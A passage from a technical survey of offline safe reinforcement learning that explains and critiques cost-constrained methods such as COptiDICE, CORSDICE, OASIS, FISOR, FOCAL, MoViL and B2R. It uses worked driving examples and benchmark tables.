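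E_d[c(s,a)] ≤ (1 − γ)κ.

A discounted limit of 10 becomes 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99. The reward in the advantage changes from r to r − λc, and the multiplier λ rises when the weighted cost E_log[wc] exceeds the limit. In principle, one convex minimisation over ν and λ replaces training critics, a policy and a multiplier separately.

A policy can meet this limit in the weighted data and still break it when deployed, because the weighted average is subject to sampling error. If a short log contains no skids, for example, the weight for braking multiplies a recorded cost of zero. The optimisation also tends to give more weight to pairs whose recorded costs are low by chance, so the selection effect described earlier occurs even without a critic.

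COptiDICE therefore constrains an upper estimate of the cost. To compute this estimate, it finds the mix of logged transitions that maximizes the weighted cost while staying within a KL divergence of ε from the original mix. The reweighted data must still satisfy the flow constraint.

Suppose half of the risky steps in the first example cost 10 and the other half cost nothing. Their average is still 5 and the estimate is still 2. If the costly ones rise from 5% to 6% of the log and the harmless ones fall to 4%, the estimate becomes 0.06 × 4 × 10 = 2.4. That change has a KL divergence of about 0.002. Allowing 0.008 gives shares of 7% and 3% and an estimate of 2.8. (This simplified version requires only that the weights still average 1.)

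The full calculation reduces to minimising

τ log E_log[exp((w(c + γχ(s') − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s_0))/τ)] + τε

over a number τ ≥ 0 and a function χ of the state. The exponential makes high-cost transitions count for more, and χ enforces the flow constraint. The idea comes from CoinDICE, an evaluation method that re-estimates w as the mix changes and gives a valid confidence bound for large samples. COptiDICE keeps w fixed, which saves a nested optimisation, and treats ε as a setting to tune.

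The upper estimate can only shift weight among recorded transitions, so the missing pair that costs 50 has a share of zero at every ε. If the log contains no violations, the upper estimate is also zero.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 small random environments, each with 50 states, four actions and a cost limit of 0.1 per step. The recorded policy had a cost of 0.09 or 0.11, and the logs held between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. A baseline that fitted a model to the log and planned within it severely exceeded the limit when data were scarce. COptiDICE without the upper estimate did better when the recorded policy was safe but exceeded the limit when the recorded policy did. With the upper estimate, it generally met the limit in both cases, though it lost some reward on the smallest logs.

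This was a fairly mild test of large weights, because a better policy did not have to differ much from the recorded ones. Those policies had costs close to the limit and already achieved 90% of the available improvement over random behaviour.

The second test used four simulated control tasks, including a walker and a humanoid. In the main datasets, 80% of the trajectories met the constraint. The version without the upper estimate still often violated the constraint. The full version was more reliable and earned much more reward than plain imitation. When Lee and colleagues increased the share of unsafe trajectories on the walker task, every method's cost rose, which is a drawback of using a penalty to keep the policy close to its data.

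### A shortcut that breaks the cost estimate

OptiDICE often trains poorly on large problems. Later methods improved it with a semi-gradient, which ordinary critics also use. They treat ν(s') as a fixed target, so each update changes only ν(s). They also replace the starting states with states from the whole log. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested a simple version called SemiDICE on nine D4RL datasets for simulated robots. SemiDICE beat OptiDICE on eight of them, and on one Hopper dataset it scored 74 while OptiDICE scored 20.

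The same paper proves that the resulting weights no longer estimate cost. The reason lies in the derivative of the loss with respect to ν(s). In OptiDICE, ν(s) appears both where s is the current state and where s is the next state. Setting the full derivative to zero gives

(1 − γ)p_0(s) + γ Σ d_D(s̄,ā)w(s̄,ā)P(s|s̄,ā) − Σ_a d_D(s,a)w(s,a) = 0,

which is the flow constraint. The semi-gradient drops the middle term, the one that counts arrivals from other states. With logged states in place of starting states, what remains is

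Σ_a d_D(s,a) − Σ_a d_D(s,a)w(s,a) = 0.

Dividing by the state's share of the log shows that the weights average 1 over the recorded actions in each state. Each weight measures how much more or less often the policy should choose an action in that state than the log does. The paper calls this a policy correction. It leaves each state's share of the data unchanged, even if the new policy would visit that state far more often.

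In a simple example, recorded drivers at a junction chose a motorway and a mountain road equally often. The junction accounts for 20% of the logged steps and each road for 40%, and every step on the mountain road costs 5. A new policy always takes the mountain road, so 80% of its steps are there and its average cost is 4 per step. The policy correction gives a weight of 2 to choosing the mountain road at the junction. The mountain road has only one recorded action, which gets a weight of 1, so the estimated cost is 0.4 × 1 × 5 = 2. The policy therefore passes a limit of 3 per step, although its true cost is 4.

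A 40% share for the mountain road violates the flow constraint. With γ = 0.8, if the policy spent 40% of its time there, the discounted share arriving on the road or staying on it should be 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.48, not 0.4. The constraint holds only at a share of 0.8, since 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8.

This error does little harm when the only goal is reward, because a learner can still imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. But the rule that adjusts λ requires the policy's total cost, which a policy correction can't provide.

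### How CORSDICE repairs the estimate

CORSDICE, the method that the paper proposes, keeps SemiDICE for improving the policy and adds a separate calculation of how often that policy visits each state. Write w(a|s) for the policy correction and w(s) for the missing state weight. The flow constraint requires

w(s)d_D(s) = (1 − γ)p_0(s) + γ Σ P(s|s̄,ā)w(s̄)w(ā|s̄)d_D(s̄,ā).

Each state has one equation, and together the equations determine w(s). In the example, the state weight for the mountain road is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The action weight is 1, so the estimate is 0.4 × 2 × 1 × 5 = 4, which is correct.

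For large problems, CORSDICE adds an f-divergence to turn these equations into a convex optimisation. The f-divergence doesn't change the solution, because the equations already determine it. One average appears inside a convex function, where using a single logged transition in its place would bias the result, so CORSDICE uses an extra network to estimate it. The algorithm then adjusts λ using the cost weighted by w(s)w(a|s).

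The paper tested the correction on policies trained for reward by comparing their estimated returns with the returns measured in simulation. The figures are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Estimation method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE's policy correction alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With CORSDICE's state weights | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
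| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

IHOPE also computes state weights from the policy correction, but it trains them against an adversarial network, which the paper describes as less stable. The same weights apply to reward and cost, so the improvement should carry over to cost estimates, but sparse costs could be harder to estimate than the robots' frequent rewards.

On the DSRL benchmark, CORSDICE had a normalised cost below 1 on all 38 tasks. COptiDICE met the limit of 1 on 13 tasks, including one where its cost was exactly 1.00. Each cell below gives the average normalised reward, with the normalised cost in brackets.

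| Suite | Imitating safe trajectories | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.35 (0.68) | 0.48 (1.78) | 0.40 (0.71) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.49 (0.84) | 0.59 (1.47) | 0.54 (0.77) |
| MetaDrive | 0.45 (0.18) | 0.73 (1.58) | 0.62 (0.85) |

Simple imitation of the safe trajectories also did well on average, but it exceeded the limit on eight tasks.

The perfect safety record is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned each method by random search and reported the safe agent with the highest reward, or the least unsafe agent if none was safe. Selecting agents this way requires running the policies, so someone with only logged data couldn't do it. It also helps to explain why many of CORSDICE's costs were just below the limit, such as 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The comparison does not include SemiDICE without the repair, so we can't tell how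 much of the safety came from the better cost estimate.

### OASIS: generating a better dataset

Every method so far keeps the recorded transitions and changes their weights. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) first tried a similar method, with weights based on each trajectory's reward and cost. It worked when the log had full coverage. It did not work on a "tempting" dataset, where safe trajectories with high reward are scarce, because the transitions that needed more weight were missing.

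One name for the underlying problem is safe dataset mismatch. A learner that must stay close to the logged behavior becomes reckless if most of that behavior is reckless, and earns little reward if most of it is overly cautious.

OASIS generates a new dataset in four steps:

- It trains a diffusion model on short sequences of recorded states, each labelled with its total reward and cost. The model learns to turn random noise into a realistic sequence with the requested totals.
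- It picks a real starting state from the log and requests a cost that suits the limit, together with a high reward.
- A second network infers which action would lead from each generated state to the next.
- Two more networks assign a reward and a cost to each generated transition.

BCQ-Lagrangian, an ordinary offline method, then trains a policy on the resulting data. The generator can combine the careful first half of one drive with the efficient second half of another, which reweighting whole trajectories cannot do.

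Yao and colleagues prove that the final policy exceeds the cost limit by at most 2c_max/(1 − γ) times the sum of several errors, where c_max is the largest cost of a single step. The errors cover the generated states, the inferred actions and the policy's departure from the generated data. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so a combined error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10. The bound has no term for mistakes in the cost labels. A network trained on the log predicts those labels, and its prediction for a generated transition unlike any recorded one is the kind of guess that distribution correction was supposed to avoid.

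The main test used tempting datasets for six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 20. The table shows the published results averaged over the tasks.

| Learner and data | Reward | Normalised cost | Safe tasks out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian, original log | 0.78 | 3.21 | 0 |
| COptiDICE, original log | 0.64 | 2.30 | 2 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian, data from a variational autoencoder | 0.41 | 1.78 | 1 |
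| BCQ-Lagrangian, data from OASIS | 0.55 | 0.53 | 6 |

The first and last rows use the same learner, so the difference in their results comes from the generated data. The diffusion model's data changed with the cost and reward the researchers requested, while the autoencoder's stayed much the same. On one task, a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the original was enough to train a good policy.

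Each result is an average of three training runs, which varied a lot. On CarCircle the average cost was 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least one of the three runs must have exceeded the limit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding all violations remains difficult with imperfect data, and that generating the data adds to the training time.

### Large weights and missing pairs

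A weighted average becomes unreliable when a few transitions carry most of the weight. In the first example, 10% of the steps were risky and each had a weight of 4. With 1,000 independent steps and known weights, the standard error of the estimate is 0.19. If only 0.1% of the steps were risky, the weight would be 400 and the standard error would be 2.0, as large as the cost itself. The log would also have a 37% chance of containing no risky steps, which would make the estimate zero.

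The f-divergence penalty keeps the weights small. A larger α makes the estimate steadier but also keeps the policy closer to the logged behavior. This is useful when the recorded drivers were careful, but in Lee and colleagues' experiments it reduced safety when they were not.

Lee and colleagues explain that when a state-action pair is missing from the data, COptiDICE solves a smaller problem containing only the recorded states and actions. On roads A and B, it would give no weight to accelerating into the blind bend, so the resulting policy would brake on both. They also ran a test in which the recorded policy used only one of the four actions, and no method could improve on it. With two or three actions in the log, the methods had more room to improve.

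### Turning the weights into a policy

The weights describe how often to take each recorded action. A vehicle needs a policy that can choose an action in any state, and the usual way to get one is weighted imitation, which trains a network to maximise

E_log[w(s,a) log π(a|s)].

The network then has to generalise, and nothing in the cost estimate accounts for how it does so.

OptiDICE can give zero weight to every recorded action in a state because the best policy would never go there. The network then learns nothing about that state from imitation, even though the log contains examples of it. If a gust of wind pushes the vehicle there, the policy's choice is arbitrary. SemiDICE avoids this because its weights average 1 in every recorded state.

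The learned policy can also fail when the log supports two good choices but not a compromise between them. If half of the heavily weighted drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, a policy that can represent only one bell-shaped range of steering angles will centre it on the obstacle. COptiDICE reduces this risk by letting the policy combine five such ranges. *AlberDICE* (2023) describes a similar failure for teams of agents. For example, two cars might meet repeatedly on a narrow road, with both keeping left in half of the recorded meetings and both keeping right in the other half. If each car independently imitates its own recorded actions, the two will choose mismatched sides half the time, which never happened in the log.

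Some ways of improving this last step bring back the queries that the method had avoided. In OptiDICE, Lee and colleagues found that weighted imitation performed poorly in practice, because few logged actions carry much weight when the best policy differs greatly from the recorded one. They instead trained the policy on its own sampled actions, using a network that predicts w to score them. They also penalised the policy for departing from an imitation of the log. A version of CORSDICE with a diffusion policy samples up to 128 actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value. Both procedures favour actions that a network has overrated.

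The cost estimate still describes the weighted log, not the network that drives the vehicle. If the network takes an unrecorded action with a cost of 50 on 1% of steps, the true average cost rises by about 0.5 per step, but the estimate used to set λ does not change.

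## Learning only from actions in the data

An ordinary cost critic has to guess because its Bellman target contains an action a' that the new policy chose. Suppose the target uses the recorded driver's next action instead:

c + γQ_c(s',a'), with s' and a' both from the log.

The target now uses predictions only for state-action pairs in the data. But the critic learns the cost of driving as the recorded drivers did, including their mistakes. If they took three actions equally often in some state, and those actions cost 1, 4 and 10, the critic estimates the cost from that state onward as 5. A policy that always took the lowest-cost action would incur only 1. In-sample methods try to find the better logged actions without evaluating actions outside the data.

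### Expectile regression

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, find the better actions by changing the loss. Their algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), deals with reward and looks for the highest-valued logged action. The reversed form, for cost, trains a state value V_c(s) to minimise

E_log[|τ − 1(u > 0)| u²], where u = Q_c(s,a) − V_c(s).

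The indicator 1(u > 0) equals 1 if the logged action's cost exceeds V_c(s) and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, the loss is ordinary squared error and V_c(s) is the mean. With τ = 0.9, actions with costs below V_c(s) get a weight of 0.9 and those with costs above it get 0.1, so the lower-cost actions pull V_c(s) down. Statisticians call the result an expectile.

For the costs 1, 4 and 10, the answer at τ = 0.9 lies between 1 and 4. Setting the derivative to zero gives

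0.9(1 − V) + 0.1(4 − V) + 0.1(10 − V) = 0,

so V = 2.3/1.1, or about 2.1. A larger τ brings the value closer to the lowest logged cost:

| τ | Value of the state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 |

Training alternates between two updates. One fits V_c(s) to the critic's estimates for logged actions, using the lopsided loss. The other fits Q_c(s,a) to the target c + γV_c(s') with ordinary squared error. A policy then learns to imitate the logged actions, with larger weights on the better ones, without affecting the learned values. In IQL the weight is exp(β(Q_r − V_r)), where β sets how strongly the policy favours high-valued actions.

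The two updates can't be merged into one, because the lopsided loss would then favour lucky outcomes as well as good actions. For example, braking in s2 has an average cost of 1 because of an occasional skid, but an expectile over its outcomes at τ = 0.9 would be only 0.12. To avoid this, Q_c averages over outcomes and V_c takes the expectile over actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, an expectile approaches the highest possible value, and that IQL's state value never exceeds the best that logged actions can achieve. The corresponding bound for cost is that V_c(s) never falls below the lowest cost achievable with logged actions. This holds when the averages are exact and the critic has no fitting error.

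With real data, the lowest estimate among logged actions can still be too low. If all three actions have a true cost of 5 and the estimates 1, 4 and 10 differ only because of sampling noise, the value of 2.1 is 2.9 too low. The selection effect causes this error too, but here more recordings of the same drivers would correct it.

A safe action that few drivers took has little influence on the learned value. If the action costing 1 makes up 1% of the log and the other actions split the rest equally, the value at τ = 0.9 is 4.5. Raising τ gives the rare action more influence but also makes training depend on fewer examples. In tests on reward rather than cost, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting τ too high cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

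### Joining safe pieces of different drives

A policy that stays close to the behaviour of reckless drivers may drive recklessly too. This is a problem for plain imitation and for critics that only average over recorded behaviour. Expectile regression partly addresses this problem because it can combine the good parts of different drives.

Suppose a road has two bends with a straight between them. Driver A takes the first bend carefully and the second recklessly, and driver B does the reverse. Reckless driving in a bend costs 20, so each drive costs 20. On the straight, half of the recorded continuations cost 20 and half cost nothing. Their average cost is 10, but the expectile at τ = 0.9 is 2. Without discounting, the critic therefore estimates that taking the first bend carefully costs 2, and a τ closer to 1 brings the estimate near zero. The resulting policy can take both bends carefully,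 which neither driver did.

Researchers call this stitching. Kostrikov and colleagues report that it matters most in maze tasks, where methods that only evaluate the recorded policy did very badly and IQL did much better.

Stitching requires the two drives to pass through the same state. If driver B reaches the second bend at 40 km/h and driver A at 90 km/h, B's gentle braking is little evidence of what A could have done. In practice, no two drivers pass through exactly the same state, so most logged states have a single recorded action. The expectile then depends on the network generalising across neighbouring states. IQL removes untried actions from the target, but a network can still value the fast car's state as if the slow car's safe option were available there.

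Sometimes the data contain no safe action for a state. If the logged actions there cost 10, 15 and 20, the state's value, learned only from those actions, can't correctly fall below 10. This estimate can help the policy avoid the state, but it doesn't help a vehicle already there. Zhang and colleagues allow untried actions in such emergencies. They train their safety critic with expectile regression but let the recovery policy follow the critic's gradient away from the logged actions. The critic's value for the new action is again a guess, but that guess is no longer used in the critic's own training targets.

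### FISOR

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the reversed expectile to learn the feasibility value function, which gives the worst future violation under the safest policy. Its method, FISOR, aims for zero violations, so it has no cost limit or Lagrange multiplier.

FISOR first learns which states are feasible, using the discounted recursion for Q_h given earlier. In that recursion, V_h(s') is the minimum of Q_h over all actions available in s', including those not in the data. FISOR replaces this minimum with a reversed expectile over the logged actions, with τ = 0.9.

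An ordinary cost critic with a limit of zero could in principle do the same job. But costs are never negative, so a safe state's true value is exactly zero, and even a small overestimate makes it look unsafe. Feasibility values lie on both sides of zero, which leaves room for error. When Zheng and colleagues used a cost critic instead on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03 and average normalised cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12.

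The scale of h, the function that marks violations, also affects which actions count as unsafe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which follows FISOR's construction, sets h to −1 in states without a cost and 25 in states with one. The learned value t steps before an unavoidable violation is then −1 + 26γ^t. At γ = 0.99, this stays positive up to 324 steps ahead, compared with 68 steps when h is −1 or +1. The larger value also means that a smaller risk is enough to make an action count as unsafe. An action with a 5% risk of an immediate violation has a value of 0.29 and counts as unsafe, whereas with +1 the risk would have to exceed 50%.

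FISOR then learns reward values with standard IQL, ignoring cost. Finally, it trains a policy by weighted imitation. The weight on a logged action depends on the state:

- In a feasible state, a safe action (Q_h ≤ 0) has a weight of exp(α₁A_r), where A_r is its reward advantage, Q_r − V_r. An unsafe action has a weight of zero.
- In an infeasible state, every action has a weight of exp(−α₂A_h), where A_h = Q_h − V_h. Reward plays no part.

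The parameters α₁ and α₂ control how far the policy may depart from the recorded behaviour. The weights give the exact solution for maximising the relevant advantage while keeping the policy within a set KL divergence of that behaviour.

Suppose drivers in a feasible state braked hard, braked gently and accelerated equally often, and these actions had reward advantages of −1, 0 and 2, respectively. With α₁ = 1 and no safety rule, the policy would accelerate 84% of the time. If the critic rates accelerating as unsafe, that action's weight becomes zero, and the policy brakes gently 73% of the time and hard 27% of the time.

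FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which learns to recover logged actions from noisy copies. FISOR multiplies each action's training error by its weight, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the resulting model samples from the weighted distribution. A diffusion model can represent both steering left and steering right around an obstacle without averaging them.

On six car navigation tasks, the full FISOR method had an average normalised cost of 0.53. Replacing its diffusion model with a single bell-shaped distribution raised the cost to 2.27, and giving zero weight to every action in infeasible states raised it to 4.09. Learning to recover from infeasible states therefore lowered the cost substantially, even though FISOR tries to avoid those states.

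When it runs, FISOR samples 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest Q_h. This step evaluates actions that may not be in the log, and choosing the lowest estimate tends to select underestimates. With independent errors and equal true values, the lowest of 16 estimates is too low by about 1.8 standard deviations. The effect is limited because the samples come from a model of logged behaviour and the error doesn't enter any training target.

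FISOR kept its normalised cost below 1 on all 26 tasks tested, using the same settings throughout and the stricter cost limits of 10 and 5. It did not achieve its stated aim of no violations. On one car task with a limit of 10, its normalised cost of 0.83 means an average cost of 8.3 per episode.

### Measuring the cost of the right policy

A low expectile estimates the cost of the safest action in the data. A policy that seeks reward may choose a different action, so this is the wrong estimate for checking whether the policy stays within a cost limit.

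Suppose the actions costing 1, 4 and 10 have long-term rewards of 2, 5 and 9. At τ = 0.9, the reward value is 8.0, a weighted average with 82% of the weight on the last action and 9% on each of the others. Those weights describe an implicit policy with an expected cost of 8.6. The low expectile of the costs is still 2.1, so a learner that compared 2.1 with a limit of 5 would accept a policy that exceeds the limit.

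*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) extends IQL to constrained problems and estimates cost under the same implicit policy as reward. All its updates use logged actions.

C2IQL also addresses the mismatch between discounted critics and undiscounted limits. DRCORL multiplied by a constant to convert between discounted and undiscounted costs, but the right constant depends on when the costs occur. At γ = 0.99, one violation at step 10 has a discounted cost of about 0.9, and so do ten violations around step 240. DRCORL's factor for a 1,000-step episode converts both to about 9, although the true totals are 1 and 10. C2IQL instead trains a model to reconstruct the undiscounted total from discounted values. A single discounted value doesn't determine the total, so the model has to use other information, such as how costs are usually spread over time.

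The policy also takes the cost limit as an input, so a user can change the limit without retraining. On the DSRL benchmark, Liu, Li and Zhang report higher rewards than earlier methods while staying within the cost limits. Training no longer queries unseen actions, so in that sense the problem is completely solved, as they claim, but the log still contains no information about what those actions would do.

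### FOCAL: a short step away from the log

Weighted imitation can turn small errors in the critic into large errors in the policy because its weights are exponential. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (November 2026) calculates the effect for normally distributed errors in the advantage estimates. If the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the exponent isn't rescaled, the average weight is 1.6 times too large. This rises to 7.4 times for a standard deviation of 2 and 90 times for 3. A few overrated transitions can then dominate training. Programmers usually cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap get the same weight, even if their estimated advantages differ.

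The paper's method, FOCAL, learns its reward and hazard critics in the same way as FISOR. Its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns a state and a random code into an action. In a feasible state with a safe logged action a, training minimises

‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s,â),

where â is the network's version of the action. The first term holds â near the logged action and the second moves it towards higher reward. In an infeasible state, the second term is +λ_h Q_h(s,â), which moves the action towards lower hazard. FOCAL skips unsafe actions in feasible states.

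This partly breaks the in-sample rule, because the policy update evaluates the critics at â, which is not in the log. But if a critic's value changes by at most L per unit of action, the action that minimizes the loss is within λL/2 of the logged action, or 0.2 when λ = 0.1 and L = 4. This bound applies to the training target for each action, not to what the network outputs when it runs.

FOCAL also becomes more cautious near danger. The spread of its random codes equals −V_h(s), clipped between 0.1 and 1. In a state with V_h = −1, where the critic predicts no violation ahead, the spread is 1. At −0.4 the spread is 0.4, and from −0.1 upwards it is 0.1, so the policy stays near its most typical action. The method generates 16 candidate actions, discards those the hazard critic rates unsafe and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it takes the least hazardous.

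The benchmark uses the same strict limits as FISOR's tests. Each cell gives average reward, then normalised cost in brackets.

| Suite | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 (0.39) | 0.47 (0.39) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 (0.10) | 0.54 (0.17) |
| MetaDrive | 0.36 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.70) |

FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks. On MetaDrive, its cost was much closer to the limit than FISOR's, but its reward was no higher. On one car task, its cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs, so at least one run exceeded the limit.

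Switching to capped exponential weights made the cost vary more during training and exceed the limit at several points on both tasks where the paper tested the change. FOCAL is also faster than a diffusion model, which needs many passes to produce an action. FOCAL completed 1,000 steps of a walking task in 1.43 seconds, while FISOR took about 18 seconds.

### Monotone viability learning

FISOR and FOCAL both rely on the sign of a discounted number. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (November 2026) object that discounting shrinks the signal from distant danger until fitting errors can flip the sign. Their method, MoViL, replaces the number with a series of yes-or-no questions.

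It starts with the set K₀ of states that break no rule, and repeatedly removes states from which the vehicle can't stay in the set:

K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action is certain to lead back into K_k.

A robot three steps from an unavoidable collision is in K₀, K₁ and K₂ but not in K₃. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, the sets shrink towards exactly the states from which a policy can stay safe forever.

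When only a log is available, MoViL labels a recorded transition 1 if it involved no violation and its next state is still in the set, and 0 otherwise. A network then estimates the proportion of 1s among the recorded actions in each state, and MoViL keeps the state if the estimate is at least 10%. The labels are 0 or 1 however distant the danger is. But like the expectile, the threshold handles rare safe actions poorly. If only 5% of recorded drivers found the safe way out of a state, MoViL removes that state.

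MoViL never restores a state it has removed by mistake, and removing one can lead it to remove others. It therefore keeps any recorded state from which the drive in the log continued safely for at least k more steps. In a random environment, that drive may have stayed safe by luck, and the guarantee for learning from a log assumes that there is no randomness.

MoViL's driving policy simply imitates the best fifth of the low-cost trajectories. Before each step, two networks estimate the probability that the proposed action keeps the vehicle in the safe set. If the lower estimate is below 0.99, MoViL compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The critic that predicts this cost learns the average cost of the recorded behaviour.

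Wang and Zhang checked the learned set on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. They could compute the correct set for this problem numerically. The log contained 200,000 transitions recorded under random steering.

| Method | Safe states wrongly rejected | Unsafe states wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 5.52% | 0.00% |
| MoViL | 0.62% | 0.42% |

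MoViL's set was more accurate overall, but FISOR's only mistakes were harmless ones, in which it labelled safe states as unsafe. This may be because FISOR gives violations a large positive value. A smooth network fitted to −1 on the safe side of the boundary and a much larger number on the unsafe side will tend to cross zero on the safe side. The log was also unusually favourable, because random steering near an obstacle covers actions that a careful driver would never try.

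On 17 Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks with a cost limit of 10, MoViL's normalised cost never exceeded 0.11. Its average reward was 0.56 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.58 on MetaDrive, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 for FISOR. MoViL used at most 100 layers, so it would miss a collision that became unavoidable more than 100 steps ahead.

In a test on the eight Bullet tasks, imitation alone earned the most reward, at a cost close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost earned much less reward and still had a higher cost than the full method. Wang and Zhang don't say why, but choosing actions by their low predicted cost was evidently less reliable than choosing actions that good drivers took and the safety check accepted.

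### Choosing actions without a cost critic

Imitation can also work without cost values. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a model, CDT, to continue a sequence of driving as a language model continues a text. At each step, CDT receives the recent states and actions and two targets, the reward still to earn and the cost still to incur. During training, the targets are the reward and cost the recorded driver went on to get, and CDT learns to predict the driver's action.

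A user sets both targets at the start of a run. *CORMA* (2026) describes how each step's reward and cost are then subtracted from them. If the targets are a reward of 100 and a cost of 10, and the first step earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 1, they become 98 and 9. CDT therefore responds to costs as they occur, and it can follow a different limit without retraining. It uses no Bellman target or multiplier, so no guessed cost can spread through training.

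Liu, Guo and colleagues found that adding a cost target to an existing sequence model hardly ensured safety, so CDT also makes the policy random and rewards it for staying random. They measure a dataset's difficulty as the best reward among trajectories within the cost limit minus the best reward among those at or above it. For example, if those rewards are 60 and 90, the difference is −30. When the difference was large, ordinary offline algorithms that ignored cost could still produce safe policies, but they did worse as the difference fell.

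Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, judge whole drives instead. Their method, TraC, labels the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable. It labels all the unsafe ones, and the safe ones with the lowest rewards, as undesirable. It then gives each trajectory the score

Σ γ^t α log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)),

where π_ref imitates the entire log and α sets the scale. The score rises if the new policy is more likely than π_ref to take the recorded actions. An S-shaped function turns it into a probability that the trajectory is desirable, and training adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the labels. Simply making bad actions less likely would be unstable, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. In TraC, the benefit of lowering a score fades once the classifier is confident.

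TraC's average normalised cost over the 38 DSRL tasks was below 1 in every suite: 0.92 on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.52 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.55 on MetaDrive. Without pretraining the reference policy on the log, the average cost on the Bullet tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Training on undesirable trajectories alone also worked badly, because they show only what to avoid.

TraC labels each drive as a whole, so if a driver makes one bad decision in a thousand, TraC discourages the other 999 as well, unless they also appear in desirable drives.

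### Targets that no recorded drive met

A sequence model can be given any pair of reward and cost targets, including pairs that no driver in the log achieved. Suppose the log contains drives with a reward of 60 at a cost of 10 and drives with a reward of 90 at a cost of 50. If a user asks for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10, the model has no example to imitate. It may drive recklessly to reach the reward target, and nothing in its training penalises exceeding the cost target more than falling short on reward.

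Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to treating the reward and cost targets alike, even though a model should seek high reward and only needs to keep cost within the limit. A model that tries to match the cost target learns mostly from drives whose cost was close to it, and there may be few of them. In a small driving example with a penalty for speeds above 10, a model trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit.

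Their method, B2R, discards every trajectory over the limit κ and relabels the rest. If a trajectory τ has a total cost of C(τ), each of its remaining-cost labels Ĉ_t becomes

Ĉ'_t = Ĉ_t + κ − C(τ).

With a limit of 10, a drive whose remaining cost went from 4 to 3 to 1 now has the labels 10, 9 and 7. Because every safe drive starts at 10, a request for 10 means "stay within 10", and the model can learn from all of these drives.

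Su and colleagues derive a probability of staying within the limit, but it is weak for long episodes. Their formula is at least

1 − exp(−(δ − σH)²/(2Hc_max²)),

where H is the number of steps, σ is the average error in the model's implicit cost predictions, c_max is the largest cost of a step and δ is a safety margin of at most 2κ. With κ = 20, H = 1,000, c_max = 1 and no prediction error at all, the guarantee is at most 55%. Their companion bound on average cost contains a mistake, since it can be negative. The stated assumptions support κ − δ/2 + σH.

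The experiments are stronger than the theory. B2R met the cost limits on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks and had the highest reward among safe methods on 20. Without the relabelling, costs rose in nearly every environment tested while reward stayed the same. Keeping the unsafe trajectories also raised costs.

B2R failed on three tasks in which a robot earns reward for moving in circles near a boundary. Su and colleagues attribute this to the logged data, where high reward goes with high cost and there are too few examples of precise control near the boundary. Relabelling can't supply those examples, because it only changes what the existing trajectories are used as evidence for.

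On the road with two bends, each drive has a cost of 20. With a limit of 10, B2R would discard both and have nothing left to learn from, and TraC would label both undesirable. Expectile regression could still use the careful half of each drive.

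## How the methods compare when their policies are run

The original papers used different tasks and cost limits, so their scores rarely show which method works best. Training every method on the same logs and running the finished policies in the same simulator gives a fairer comparison.

Guo and colleagues, who developed CCAC, compared the methods on nine tasks from the DSRL benchmark. They trained each method three times and ran each policy for 20 episodes. The cost limit was 10 for the speed-limited running tasks and 5 for the others. In eight of the nine logs, fewer than 10% of the recorded trajectories met the limit. Rewards are scaled so that 1 equals the reward of the best recorded trajectory within the limit.

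| Method | Main safeguard | Reward | Normalised cost | Safe tasks out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | Multiplier, actions kept near the log | 0.89 | 16.72 | 1 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | Multiplier, actions kept near the log | 0.90 | 14.40 | 1 |
| CPQ | Raised cost for unfamiliar actions | 0.66 | 14.40 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | Reweighted data | 0.78 | 7.43 | 2 |
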